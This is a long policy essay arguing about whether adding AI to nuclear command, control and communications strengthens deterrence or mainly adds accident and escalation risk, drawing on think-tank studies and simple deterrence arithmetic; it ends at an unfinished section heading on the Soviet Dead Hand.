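# The argument that AI in nuclear command and control adds accident risk without strengthening deterrence

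## What nuclear command and control does and where AI could enter it

Critics of putting artificial intelligence (AI) into nuclear command and control argue that it does nothing to deter an enemy, who already has good reason to expect retaliation. They also argue that it makes false alarms, accidents and miscalculation more likely in a system where one serious failure could start a nuclear war.

Deterrence here means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass orders to its nuclear forces. The American system comprises more than 200 programmes, and much of it is old. The Pentagon has begun to modernise it, which is why the question of AI has come up now. People who argue about "AI in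 NC3" may mean a machine that can launch missiles or a program that predicts when an antenna will need repair.

### From a warning to an order

Hays (2026) traces the American nuclear command and control sequence by imagining a large Russian first strike during a crisis in Europe. Hays wrote the study, *On the Precipice*, for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank.

The first sign of a missile attack would probably come from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes, the shortest path for missiles from Russia, and others in Massachusetts and California detect missiles launched from submarines. After false warnings in 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon issued guidance favouring what specialists call dual phenomenology, the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles,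 such as infrared and radar.

Next, people have to judge what the sensors have picked up. During the Cold War the United States gave that job to the North American Aerospace Defense Command and put the bombers and missiles under a different command. It kept the two apart to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

If the warning looks serious, a series of secure conferences begins. The first assesses the data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference brings together the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces. Each conference follows a script. In 1979, when a training tape produced a false warning of an attack, officers did not go beyond the first stage.

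Only the president can order nuclear use. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card that he carries or keeps nearby. He can choose a plan that Strategic Command prepared in advance or one that its planners have adapted to the crisis.

The command centre at the Pentagon then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by radio and satellite at once. At the same time, aircraft trailing long antennas transmit it as very-low-frequency signals, which can reach submarines under water. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that block arming without the right code. Commanders can recall bombers after launch, but not missiles.

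All of this has to fit into roughly 15 to 30 minutes for a missile from another continent, and into a few minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Hays gives the total but does not divide it among the stages. Detection and assessment use up the first part, and transmission and the crews' procedures need the last part, so leaders have only the time in between to decide.

A president has the least time to decide when the plan is to launch before the enemy's warheads land. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would do that, wait for the first detonations, or absorb the whole attack before responding. A president who chose to absorb the attack would need surviving forces and working communications much more than a few extra minutes. The value of faster software therefore depends on which of these strategies the president chooses.

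### Always and never

Nuclear command and control must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never detonate or launch without that order. American officials call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

A state could fairly easily ensure only that its nuclear weapons can be fired when ordered, or only that they are never fired without authorization. It could meet the first demand by giving every submarine captain the authority and the means to fire, and the second by storing its warheads in pieces. But many measures that serve one demand weaken the other. A lock that stops a rogue crew also stops a loyal crew whose code never arrived. Permissive action links are designed to slow the process down.

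The same conflict arises in warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a satellite system and a radar system each detect 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and that their errors are independent. If either system alone can trigger a warning, the state misses one attack in 10,000 but gets a false alarm on about two days in a thousand. If both must agree, false alarms fall to one day in a million, but the state misses about two attacks in a hundred.

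Supporters of AI can fairly reply that the trade-off holds only for sensors and software of a given quality, and that a better way of telling missiles from clutter could reduce both kinds of error at once. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer. However, the calculation above also depends on the two sources failing independently. If one program processed both feeds, a single fault could corrupt both, and the second confirmation would be much weaker evidence than it appeared.

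### Accidents, escalation and miscalculation

Writers often use "accident" for several different failures. In the strict sense, accidental use is nuclear use that no authorised leader intended and that was caused by a technical or human failure, for example if a fault in launch-control software launched a missile nobody had ordered.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state deliberately takes a step that leads to a wider war it did not intend. The American AEHF satellites carry nuclear orders, but the armed forces use them mostly for conventional traffic. An enemy might disable one to hamper a conventional campaign, and Washington might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear strike.

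A miscalculation is a deliberate decision based on a wrong belief about the facts or the other side's intentions. According to Hays, the Soviet Union nearly mistook Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, for preparations for a nuclear attack. A Soviet strike based on that belief would have been a miscalculation.

A false alarm, meaning a warning of attack when no attack is under way, can lead to any of these. If a president believed one and launched, the result would be a miscalculation rather than accidental use, because an authorised leader would have meant to launch. The distinction matters because the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an action before it happens. This protects well against a machine that fires by itself, but much less well against a launch approved by someone who has been given false information.

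### What counts as AI

Nuclear warning systems have used automation from the start. In the 1950s the American SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s software was picking out missile plumes from the background in satellite data. This automation was rules-based, meaning that the software followed instructions people had written in advance. A simple rule might flag any heat source above a certain brightness that rises at a certain speed.

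In machine learning, engineers supply many labelled examples of missile tracks and other objects, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and often nobody can fully explain why the program gave a particular answer.

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine learning models trained on enormous amounts of text. Because they generate text, they could be used to summarise intelligence or draft options. They are harder to test than a classifier that labels radar tracks, because their possible outputs aren't limited to a short list.

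Much of the confusion about whether AI is "already in" NC3 comes from how AI is defined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a February 2025 workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists. It quotes an official American definition of AI as a computer's ability to do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence, which would include SAGE. The workshop's summary describes the software now used for early warning as "classic AI", meaning rules-based, and says the United States is probably exploring machine learning. Yet a background paper for the same workshop takes AI in NC3 to mean machine learning, and reports that the armed forces have used "narrow AI tools for years" on signals intelligence and early warning. These two accounts are hard to reconcile. Early warning is certainly automated,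 but the extent to which it uses machine learning is not public.

### Four groups of uses

The possible uses fall into four groups, according to what the software does and where in the sequence it does it.

| Group | What the software would do | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Automated launch | Order nuclear use, once switched on, without a further human decision | In place of the president's decision |
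| Warning | Detect and track missiles, combine sensor data, spot faulty sensors | Detection and assessment |
| Decision support | Summarise intelligence, predict a rival's moves, plan strikes, propose options | The conferences and the president's choice |
| Communications and maintenance | Route and authenticate messages, restore broken links, schedule repairs | Transmission and daily upkeep |

Experts broadly agree on which uses of AI are the most and least risky. Hays puts launch without human authorisation in the highest class of risk and predictive maintenance in the lowest, and workshop participants saw little risk and some real benefit in maintenance. There is less agreement about the uses in between. Workshop participants counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, but they had rules-based software in mind and grew more worried when they discussed generative AI. Hays rates threat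 assessment by opaque models as high risk if it drives a decision to launch on warning, and software that only monitors the condition of the sensors as low risk.

Even communications can move up the scale. Hays imagines software that reroutes messages around damage during an attack and, in doing so, cuts a key decision-maker out of the network. This would shift some authority in practice without anyone having decided to transfer it.

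A useful test from the workshop for such cases is whether people can check the output and have time to do so. An estimate of when a radar will need a new part passes easily, but a forecast of what a rival leader will do in the next ten minutes fails. These ratings are expert judgements, and Hays calls his own illustrative. They are not based on a record of accidents with machine learning in NC3.

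### What the nuclear-armed states are known to be doing

The best public evidence concerns American warning systems. In November 2026 Agahi, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, described the existing systems as semi-automated, in which machines detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. She also reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. This is evidence that the software was in development, not that it has entered service.

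In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published a larger plan in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals with a deadline of 24 September. The office wants AI that can combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. The software must attach a confidence score to its outputs and show the reasoning behind them and where the data came from.

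The system must also produce both displays for human operators and a direct feed to other machines that can "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Its alerts should suit an analyst who approves each step, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process. The direct feed should interest critics of AI in NC3 because another machine could act on an assessment that nobody has examined.

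Still, the call mentions no nuclear role. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes the project as a missile defence tool, where an automated response might mean aiming an interceptor. Agahi links it to nuclear early warning. That inference is reasonable, since the same satellites and radars can serve both purposes, but it is not yet confirmed. At the time of the call, the Pentagon was still looking for a supplier, although a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

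The record on AI for decision support consists mostly of stated intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. AI could also enter NC3 indirectly, through Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and forces across all the armed services. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that AI is central to how the plan handles information, and that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. The plan is mainly about conventional war, but software that officers adopt for conventional operations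 could shape what they see in a nuclear crisis without anyone having approved it for that purpose.

In communications, the Space Force awarded a $2.8 billion contract in July 2025 for the first two satellites of a new system for carrying nuclear orders. The design leaves room to add AI later. Elsewhere, the workshop's participants judged much of American NC3 too old to run AI in operations, which slows adoption. They also knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding which uses to allow, or for comparing AI with simpler ways of giving leaders more time.

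Some writers make stronger claims. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from an American non-profit, says AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, but its examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in June 2026, makes the more alarming claim that AI is entering "left of launch" systems, which predict an enemy's missile launches or help to prevent them by sabotage or attack. It relies on contracting records, government documents and commanders' statements. One of these, a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, shows that they wanted left-of-launch methods, but not that AI now runs them. Both claims may well be true, but neither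 is yet as well documented as the Northrop Grumman project or the September call.

There is even less public evidence about China. Specialists at the Federation's workshop thought that Beijing might turn to AI because it worries about whether its forces would survive a first strike, particularly if American image-recognition software became good at finding mobile missile launchers, but they identified no Chinese programme. Russia inherited the Soviet Dead Hand, a system for retaliating if the leadership is destroyed, but this does not show that Moscow has added machine learning to it. Hays expects both countries to build more AI into their NC3.

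Hays wrote about the United States, and the workshop covered only one other country, so nothing can be inferred from the absence of British, French, Indian, Pakistani, Israeli or North Korean programmes from their accounts. Governments are similarly uncertain about one another's programmes, with more at stake. The workshop's participants feared that a state that couldn't see inside a rival's system would assume the worst, that the rival had already connected its warning sensors to an automated launch.

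## Whether AI could strengthen deterrence

AI in nuclear command and control strengthens deterrence only if it changes a rival's expectations in a way that makes an attack less likely. The rival has to know about the AI, or at least suspect that it exists, and find an attack less attractive as a result.

Many useful improvements fail this test. If software stops an officer from mistaking a satellite fault for a missile, nuclear war becomes less likely, but no enemy changes its plans. That is a safety gain, meaning a lower risk of accidental use, false alarms or miscalculation. Supporters and critics of AI in NC3 can easily misunderstand each other, because supporters may be describing safety gains while critics are denying deterrence gains.

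### The deterrence condition

Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from a nuclear attack and to suffer damage D if the victim retaliates. The attacker puts the chance of retaliation at p, a number between 0 and 1. The expected damage is p times D, and the threat of retaliation deters the attack when

pD > G

All three quantities are the attacker's beliefs. They may be wrong, and the defender can only guess at them.

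If D = 20G, the attacker would lose twenty times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack. The threat then works whenever p, the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it, is above G/D, or 5 per cent. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent increases the expected loss from 18G to 19G, but the attacker was already deterred at 90 per cent. If p starts at 4 per cent, the expected loss is only 0.8G and the attack looks worthwhile. Doubling p to 8 per cent raises the expected loss to 1.6G, which is enough to deter the attacker.

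The factor of twenty is invented, but the result doesn't depend on that exact figure. The rise from 90 to 95 per cent changes the decision only if D is between about 1.05 and 1.11 times G. In that range, the attacker thinks the harm from nuclear retaliation only slightly outweighs the value of the prize, perhaps because he is a leader who expects to lose power and life anyway. The rise from 4 to 8 per cent changes the decision for any D between 12.5 and 25 times G, a far wider range.

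The value of p depends on three conditions. Some of the victim's weapons must survive, the order to retaliate must reach them, and the victim's leader must be willing to give it. If these are independent, p is the product of their probabilities. For a large arsenal, an attacker might put them at 95, 90 and 90 per cent, which makes p about 77 per cent. Better communications might raise the chance of the order arriving from 90 to 99 per cent, and p to about 85 per cent, but the attacker's decision would stay the same.

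If a small arsenal had a 10 per cent chance of surviving, a 50 per cent chance of receiving the order, and an equally willing leader, p would be 4.5 per cent and the threat would fail. If better communications raised the chance of receiving the order to 90 per cent, p would be 8.1 per cent and the threat would work.

In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a Texas National Security Review roundtable, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) stress that people depart from rational calculation in large and systematic ways, especially when rushed or surprised. This is a problem for deterrence theory in general, but it adds little support to the case for AI. A leader too frightened or too confident to weigh a 90 per cent chance of ruin is unlikely to respond differently if AI raises it to 95 per cent.

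### Why critics expect little gain

Critics argue that the existing forces of the United States and Russia already make retaliation far more likely than deterrence could plausibly require. Both states keep some of their missiles on submarines, which an attacker would have to find and sink before they could fire. A state has a secure second-strike capability if it can retaliate even after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig 2021) recounts the standard view that when two rivals can destroy each other in this way, neither has an incentive to strike first.

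Trinkunas and Lin apply similar reasoning to the command systems themselves. They write that hardwired warning systems, run by people and kept apart from other networks, worked well throughout the Cold War, and that "there is arguably no need to improve on them". They add that such systems are harder for newer technologies to disrupt.

Deterrence also depends on what a rival can see. When the Soviet Union secretly tested a nuclear device in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces over the following days and weeks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts that detection with the difficulty of judging a rival's progress in AI. Horowitz (2026), in the roundtable essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that outsiders cannot directly observe how much autonomy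 a system has.

AI may even weaken deterrence. C4ISRNET's *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020) describes NC3 as one way Cold War rivals signalled their intentions and capabilities, and warns that machine learning adds uncertainty. If a rival's leaders no longer understand how a command system would behave, they might become more cautious, or they might conclude that the system is more fragile than before.

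Finally, critics say that better information for the defender does not in itself harm the attacker. An attacker fears nuclear retaliation, and suffers no extra damage if the defender's staff notice the attack a minute sooner or read a clearer summary of it. The reasons governments give for wanting AI tend to support this criticism. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a 2024 comparison of the five official nuclear-weapon states, found that all of them valued AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Pentagon calls the benefit of processing more information faster "decision advantage". None of these benefits increases the damage an attacker should expect unless it also makes retaliation more likely.

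All of this makes a reasonable case against large gains, but each part of it has exceptions.

A secure second-strike capability might not last. Horowitz describes how drones and algorithms could follow mobile missile launchers almost in real time, and how sensors in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could detect submarines. If that worked, p could fall even for a large arsenal, and improvements that look pointless at 90 per cent would start to matter. But he gives good reasons to doubt it. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country, send the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Underwater drones are small, carry little power and communicate poorly, and watching even a narrow passage would take very many sensors.

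Trinkunas and Lin add that defenders could feed false data to the surveillance systems, so that an attacker would doubt whether it had found all the weapons. This would strengthen deterrence by hiding the weapons better, and would not require any AI in the defender's own command and control.

The argument about visibility is also too strong, since people often act on things they cannot verify. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cite a warning by two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, that a missile-tracking system can be destabilising if rivals merely believe that it works. By the same logic, merely believing that a command system is tougher might deter a rival. Rivals can draw on contracts, exercises and official speeches, and intruders who repeatedly fail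 to break into a network learn something about its defences. But rivals also know that a state that wants to deter them has a motive to exaggerate. The invisibility of software therefore makes a deterrence gain unreliable but does not rule it out.

### Communications that survive an attack

AI could most clearly strengthen deterrence by helping to keep communications working during an attack. An attacker might hope to win by cutting a president off from the nuclear forces without destroying them. That plan is much less attractive if the attacker expects the president's orders to get through anyway.

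Hruby and Miller consider two ways AI could help. It could detect and respond to cyberattacks, or it could monitor the network continuously and choose the best path for each message, creating new routes when old ones fail. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, imagine networks that repair themselves after jamming or physical attack, and uncrewed aircraft that stay up for long periods to replace lost satellites. They say explicitly that such measures could enhance deterrence. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) makes the same claim about more resilient second-strike forces. Hays warns about software that reroutes messages around the wrong people, but he still wants modernisation to include AI that makes the system more resilient, and he presents his recommendations as a way to make deterrence more credible.

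Hruby and Miller argue that better cybersecurity would leave an adversary less confident that hacking would succeed, and therefore less inclined to rely on cyberweapons. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. It reduces G, the attacker's expected gain, whereas the threat of retaliation works through p and D. Suppose a successful cyberattack on a command network would be worth 100 units to a rival. If better defences cut the chance of success from 40 to 10 per cent, the expected gain drops from 40 units to 10, whatever the rival believes about retaliation.

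A state that hacks a network may think the chance of a nuclear response, p, is close to zero. Reducing G could then change its decision even if the victim has a huge and secure arsenal. Critics who consider only a massive nuclear attack miss this possibility.

Resilient communications would also improve safety. Hruby and Miller note that American and Russian doctrine both allow for a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. If the network recovered quickly, leaders would have less reason to treat the damage as the start of a larger attack, or to act before their remaining links failed. They could benefit even if the attacker knew nothing about the software.

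But AI also gives attackers another way to interfere with nuclear command and control. They could tamper with the algorithm or the data it receives, and the opacity of machine learning would make this hard to detect. The chance of the order arriving, one of the factors multiplied to give p, could therefore fall instead of rising. Hruby and Miller want militaries to learn from less dangerous systems first, and they warn that it could be destabilising if one nuclear-armed state improved its cyber defences and others did not. Horowitz and colleagues call many of the possible improvements speculative.

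Critics can also ask why the extra resilience has to come from AI. More radio links, aircraft and satellites would also help an order get through, and a rival could count some of them. The usual answer is that existing defences will not stay adequate. Hruby and Miller think AI may be necessary to defend a modern digital command system, partly because attackers will use AI to automate their own attacks. If they are right, AI should be judged against a system in which the chance that an order gets through is falling. Software that kept that chance at 90 per cent when it would otherwise have fallen to 3 per cent would do a great deal for deterrence without any visible improvement.

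That argument is serious, but it applies only to cyber defence, not to AI in NC3 generally. It also depends on an earlier decision to connect the system in ways that expose it to hackers. Trinkunas and Lin would rather keep the system isolated, as before, although ageing equipment will eventually need replacing and some of the replacements will be digital.

### Better warning

For a state with missile submarines at sea, earlier warning adds little to the threat of retaliation, since the submarines can fire even if nobody saw the attack coming. Earlier warning can matter a lot for a state whose missiles sit in silos. An attacker might expect to destroy those missiles on the ground, but the plan fails if the defender's warning system is good enough to let them launch first. In that case, better information for the defender exposes the attacker to more retaliation.

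China is the clearest case in which AI could strengthen deterrence. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials worry more about missing a surprise attack than about false alarms, which is partly why China has invested heavily in AI for decision support. If the software worked, and American leaders believed that it did, an American first strike would look less promising. But the gain would depend on China being willing to launch on warning, which would make any false alarm far more dangerous.

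Better information could also help a victim identify whom to retaliate against. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI might help to trace a cyberattack to its source by recognising patterns in the attacker's behaviour. A state that expects little chance of retaliation because it counts on remaining anonymous would then have to reconsider. This seems a plausible but modest gain for deterrence, and it applies more to hackers than to missile forces.

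Better warning for one side can look like a threat to the other. Russia says it wants fast, manoeuvrable hypersonic nuclear missiles so that it can evade American missile defences. Hruby and Miller explain that the United States would see better tracking of these missiles as extra warning time, whereas Russia would see it as a step towards intercepting them. If Russia lost confidence in its ability to retaliate after a first strike, it might look for new ways to penetrate the defences.

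Hruby and Miller find the detection of launch preparations even more troubling. Software that spots a mobile missile getting ready to fire could give earlier warning, but it could also help an enemy destroy the missile. A state with a small arsenal might respond by building more missiles, launching on warning or planning to use its weapons first. Hruby and Miller's conclusion that AI is likely to be stabilising in warning systems therefore applies mainly to AI that works with today's satellites and radars, and only if militaries manage the risks. They are much less confident about large new sensor networks.

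Some claims for better warning concern safety rather than deterrence. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided people understand the risks better. War on the Rocks goes further and says that better warning would strengthen deterrence. Messmer's claim is easier to defend, because a safety gain requires only that the software work and its users interpret it correctly. To strengthen deterrence, a rival must also learn of the improvement, believe in it, and be close enough to attacking for it to change the decision.

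It is hard to know whether machine learning can tell missiles from false alarms more reliably, because there have been so few attacks to learn from.

### Quicker planning

Some writers who would keep AI away from launch decisions still want planners to use it. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similar case. It argues that planners could use AI to explore millions of scenarios instead of the handful they examine now, and that this would be useful for mapping the paths a rival might take, not for predicting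 which one it will take.

These arguments are about making better decisions, which would improve safety if the tools work. A president who can see that a proposed strike would probably provoke a larger one may choose something else. Hruby and Miller imagine a system that plays out the next several steps of a conflict against itself, as game-playing programs do, and gives leaders clearer ways to avoid a nuclear exchange. But they are unsure that all of this needs AI. Planners can already calculate blast, radiation and the effects of weather with conventional software.

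The best case that planning tools could deter a rival concerns limited attacks, where the rival may doubt the defender's willingness to respond more than its ability. The war in Ukraine illustrates the difference. Western governments openly supplied Ukraine with advanced weapons despite Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats, and Trinkunas and Lin think repeating the threats has damaged Russia's credibility. Presumably, people in those governments doubted that Putin would order a launch, and few imagined that his order would fail to reach the missiles.

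Planning software might help with this kind of doubt if it gave a leader more options for a proportionate response. A rival may find the threat of a small strike more believable than a threat to destroy its cities. This would raise the third component of p, the leader's willingness, which better communications cannot affect. However, an American president already has a range of plans to choose from, and AI would only add to them. Careful analysis may also persuade a leader that retaliation would only make things worse. Even if that were good advice, a rival who expected the leader to receive it would have less to fear.

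Some would go further and delegate retaliation to a machine, so that a leader's reluctance could not prevent it. That raises different questions about credibility and creates far greater dangers.

### Stability and reassurance

Cox and Williams (2021) oppose the critics most directly, arguing in *The Unavoidable Technology* that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. The word "unavoidable" implies a second argument, that if AI is going to enter nuclear systems anyway, opposing it in general achieves little and it is more useful to direct it towards safer uses. Hruby and Miller also think its adoption appears inevitable, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade if current trends continue.

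However, strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first, is not quite the same as deterrence. Hruby and Miller describe two proposals by Cox and Williams. One would ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis. The other would have the five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold yearly discussions on the benefits and risks of technologies such as AI. Both might well make war less likely by restricting dangerous weapons and reducing misunderstanding, but neither would make retaliation more certain or more damaging.

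The distinction also affects how to read the ratings that Hruby and Miller give to different uses of AI in NC3. They judge reliable communication the most beneficial, most stabilising and least risky use. They see benefits in decision support and early warning, but want states to study the risks and the effects on stability closely before using AI for either. They rate automated retaliatory launch the riskiest and most destabilising use. These are careful judgements about mostly hypothetical systems, and "stabilising" covers several mechanisms, some of which are unrelated to a rival's fear of punishment.

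The simple condition does not fully capture one of those mechanisms. In a crisis, a leader may be choosing between attacking and risking an attack, rather than between attacking and peace. Suppose the leader expects that being struck first would mean a loss of 25G. With D = 20G and p at 90 per cent, striking first brings a gain of G and an expected loss of 18G, for a net loss of 17G. The expected loss from waiting is 25G multiplied by the chance that the other side will attack. On these figures, striking first looks less harmful than waiting once the leader puts that chance above 68 per cent.

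Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent moves this threshold from 68 to 72 per cent. So even for a state with a secure arsenal, more certain retaliation can sometimes deter, which qualifies the critics' argument. But it changes the decision only for a leader who puts the chance of an attack between 68 and 72 per cent. Lowering that estimate has a much larger effect. If better information persuades the leader that the chance is 20 per cent, striking first makes no sense at either value of p.

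AI could conceivably provide such reassurance. Hruby and Miller give the example of a system that confirms no massive attack is under way while panic is spreading on social media. A leader can benefit from such a system even if the rival knows nothing about it. But visibility becomes a problem when the purpose is to calm the rival. Moscow might worry less about a mistaken American launch if it knew that American warning systems had improved, but it would need some way to find out.

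Horowitz also argues that militaries want their systems to work and that leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear escalation, so awareness of the dangers could make them more cautious about what they automate. This is a reason to doubt that governments will adopt AI recklessly, but it does not show that careful adoption would deter an enemy.

Kroenig argues that new technologies in the hands of the United States and its allies will probably reinforce strategic stability, and that nobody can judge their effect without considering the geopolitical situation. The second point is a fair criticism of purely technical arguments, because G depends on what a state wants. But the argument covers emerging technologies in general, across entire armed forces, so it is weak evidence about software in nuclear command and control.

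### States with vulnerable arsenals

The strongest exception to the claim that AI would not strengthen deterrence concerns states that are unsure whether they could retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation becomes more attractive the more a country fears losing its ability to strike back. A country with a secure arsenal has little to gain from automation and can avoid the risk of accidents. A less secure one might automate its warning systems to respond faster, or its launch procedures to ensure retaliation.

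Horowitz later named North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, as states that might be more tempted. He also suggested that Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could come from a sense that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which would make it rely more on nuclear weapons. Hruby and Miller point out that China's worry about the tracking of mobile missiles also applies to North Korea, which likewise relies on them to retaliate.

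AI's effect on deterrence depends on how likely a rival already thinks retaliation is. If a rival put North Korea's chance of retaliating at a hypothetical 4 per cent, a small increase could prevent an attack. The same software would not strengthen American deterrence, because rivals already expect the United States to retaliate. The critics' general claim that AI adds nothing to deterrence therefore applies only to particular countries.

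Even in this exception, better communications help only if some weapons survive to receive the order. If a rival thinks there is only a 3 per cent chance that any would survive, p cannot exceed 3 per cent however good the network is. A state in that position would do better to hide its missiles more effectively or put some at sea. It would also have to convince its enemies that the new software worked, which a secretive government may find difficult.

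The states that stand to gain the most deterrence from AI also have the strongest motive to accept unsafe systems. Horowitz and colleagues expect insecure countries to tolerate more risk in exchange for survivability. Horowitz adds that autocratic rulers may welcome automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Removing people who might refuse an order would make retaliation more likely, but it would also remove people who might notice a mistake. AI may therefore add more accident risk in these countries, even though they are also where it is most likely to strengthen deterrence.

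All of this is a prediction about motives, and Horowitz says the evidence is still to come. The prediction does not show that Pakistan or North Korea has put AI into its nuclear command and control.

### How strong a claim the critics make

The number of people who believe that AI adds nothing to deterrence is easy to overstate. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for writing on the subject since 2022 and got several hundred results. Leaving out work by or about the US military and work on arms control, he judged the prevailing view to be negative. This is a rough way to measure opinion, and the objections he found concerned strategic stability and the risk of escalation, especially by accident. Someone can have both worries and still think that resilient communications would deter an enemy. Lin calls the negative views "not unfounded", but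 does not accept them without qualification.

Few people seem to have argued in print that AI in NC3 would bring no deterrence gain at all. Trinkunas and Lin come closest when they say that there is arguably no need to improve on hardwired systems, but this hedged remark concerns warning more than communications. Elsewhere in the article, they say that emerging technologies may improve deterrence under some circumstances, and that good cybersecurity helps leaders convey their intentions reliably to forces in the field. They describe the roundtable's contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term, but that pessimism is about the overall effect and is compatible with some gains.

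Hruby and Miller write that it is hard to see why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed, given that nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter. But they find several other uses of AI stabilising. Horowitz and colleagues accept that AI could strengthen deterrence, but doubt that most states will take the risks needed to achieve this.

Horowitz, the most cautious of all, thinks there is too little evidence for a strong empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability, "or even a weak one". His caution applies to the critics as much as to their opponents. The better-supported version of the critics' claim is that a state with a secure second strike would gain little deterrence from AI. The most likely exception is the defence of its communications. The critics also have to show that the added risk of accidents outweighs any small gain.

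## Automated launch and the credibility of nuclear threats

Automated launch is the hardest test for the claim that AI adds nothing to deterrence, though hardly any specialist recommends it. Better warning and communications can only help a leader who is willing to retaliate. An automated launch system does not depend on the leader's willingness, which is what an enemy doubts most about many nuclear threats.

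### Threats that would be suicidal to carry out

Few people doubt that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack on its own cities, but a threat to start a nuclear war over something smaller is much less believable when the rival could destroy the country in return. French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. A rival who reasons the same way will expect a sane leader not to carry out the threat.

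In the 1960s, Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, offered a way round this problem. A leader cannot plausibly promise to commit suicide but can create a danger that neither side fully controls, a tactic strategists call brinkmanship. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless the other obeys, the threat is hard to believe, since both would die. But if that climber moves to the edge and lifts a foot, both might fall, and the other may give in to end the danger.

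Leaders can also tie their own hands by making it difficult or impossible to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Leaders can do a weaker version of this by making threats in public, putting their forces on hair-trigger alert or giving junior officers the authority to fire, but a person must still choose to launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that an automated system ties a leader's hands more tightly, because a computer will follow its program even when a launch would be suicidal.

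Brinkmanship and tying hands affect a rival's choice differently. Let q₁ be the chance of nuclear use if the rival crosses a red line, and q₀ the chance if it holds back. If G is what the rival would gain by crossing the line and D is the damage from a nuclear strike, the threat works when

(q₁ − q₀)D > G

The simpler condition in the previous section, pD > G, assumes that q₀, the risk to a rival who complies, is zero. Tying hands raises q₁, the risk to a rival who defies the threat. A risk of accidents raises both, and if it raises them equally, a rival who weighs only expected losses has no more reason to comply than before. Schelling's climber avoids this problem by stepping back from the edge once the other climber gives in. Similarly, an accident-prone machine gives its owner leverage only if the rival expects the owner to switch it off in return for compliance.

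### The Soviet Dead Hand

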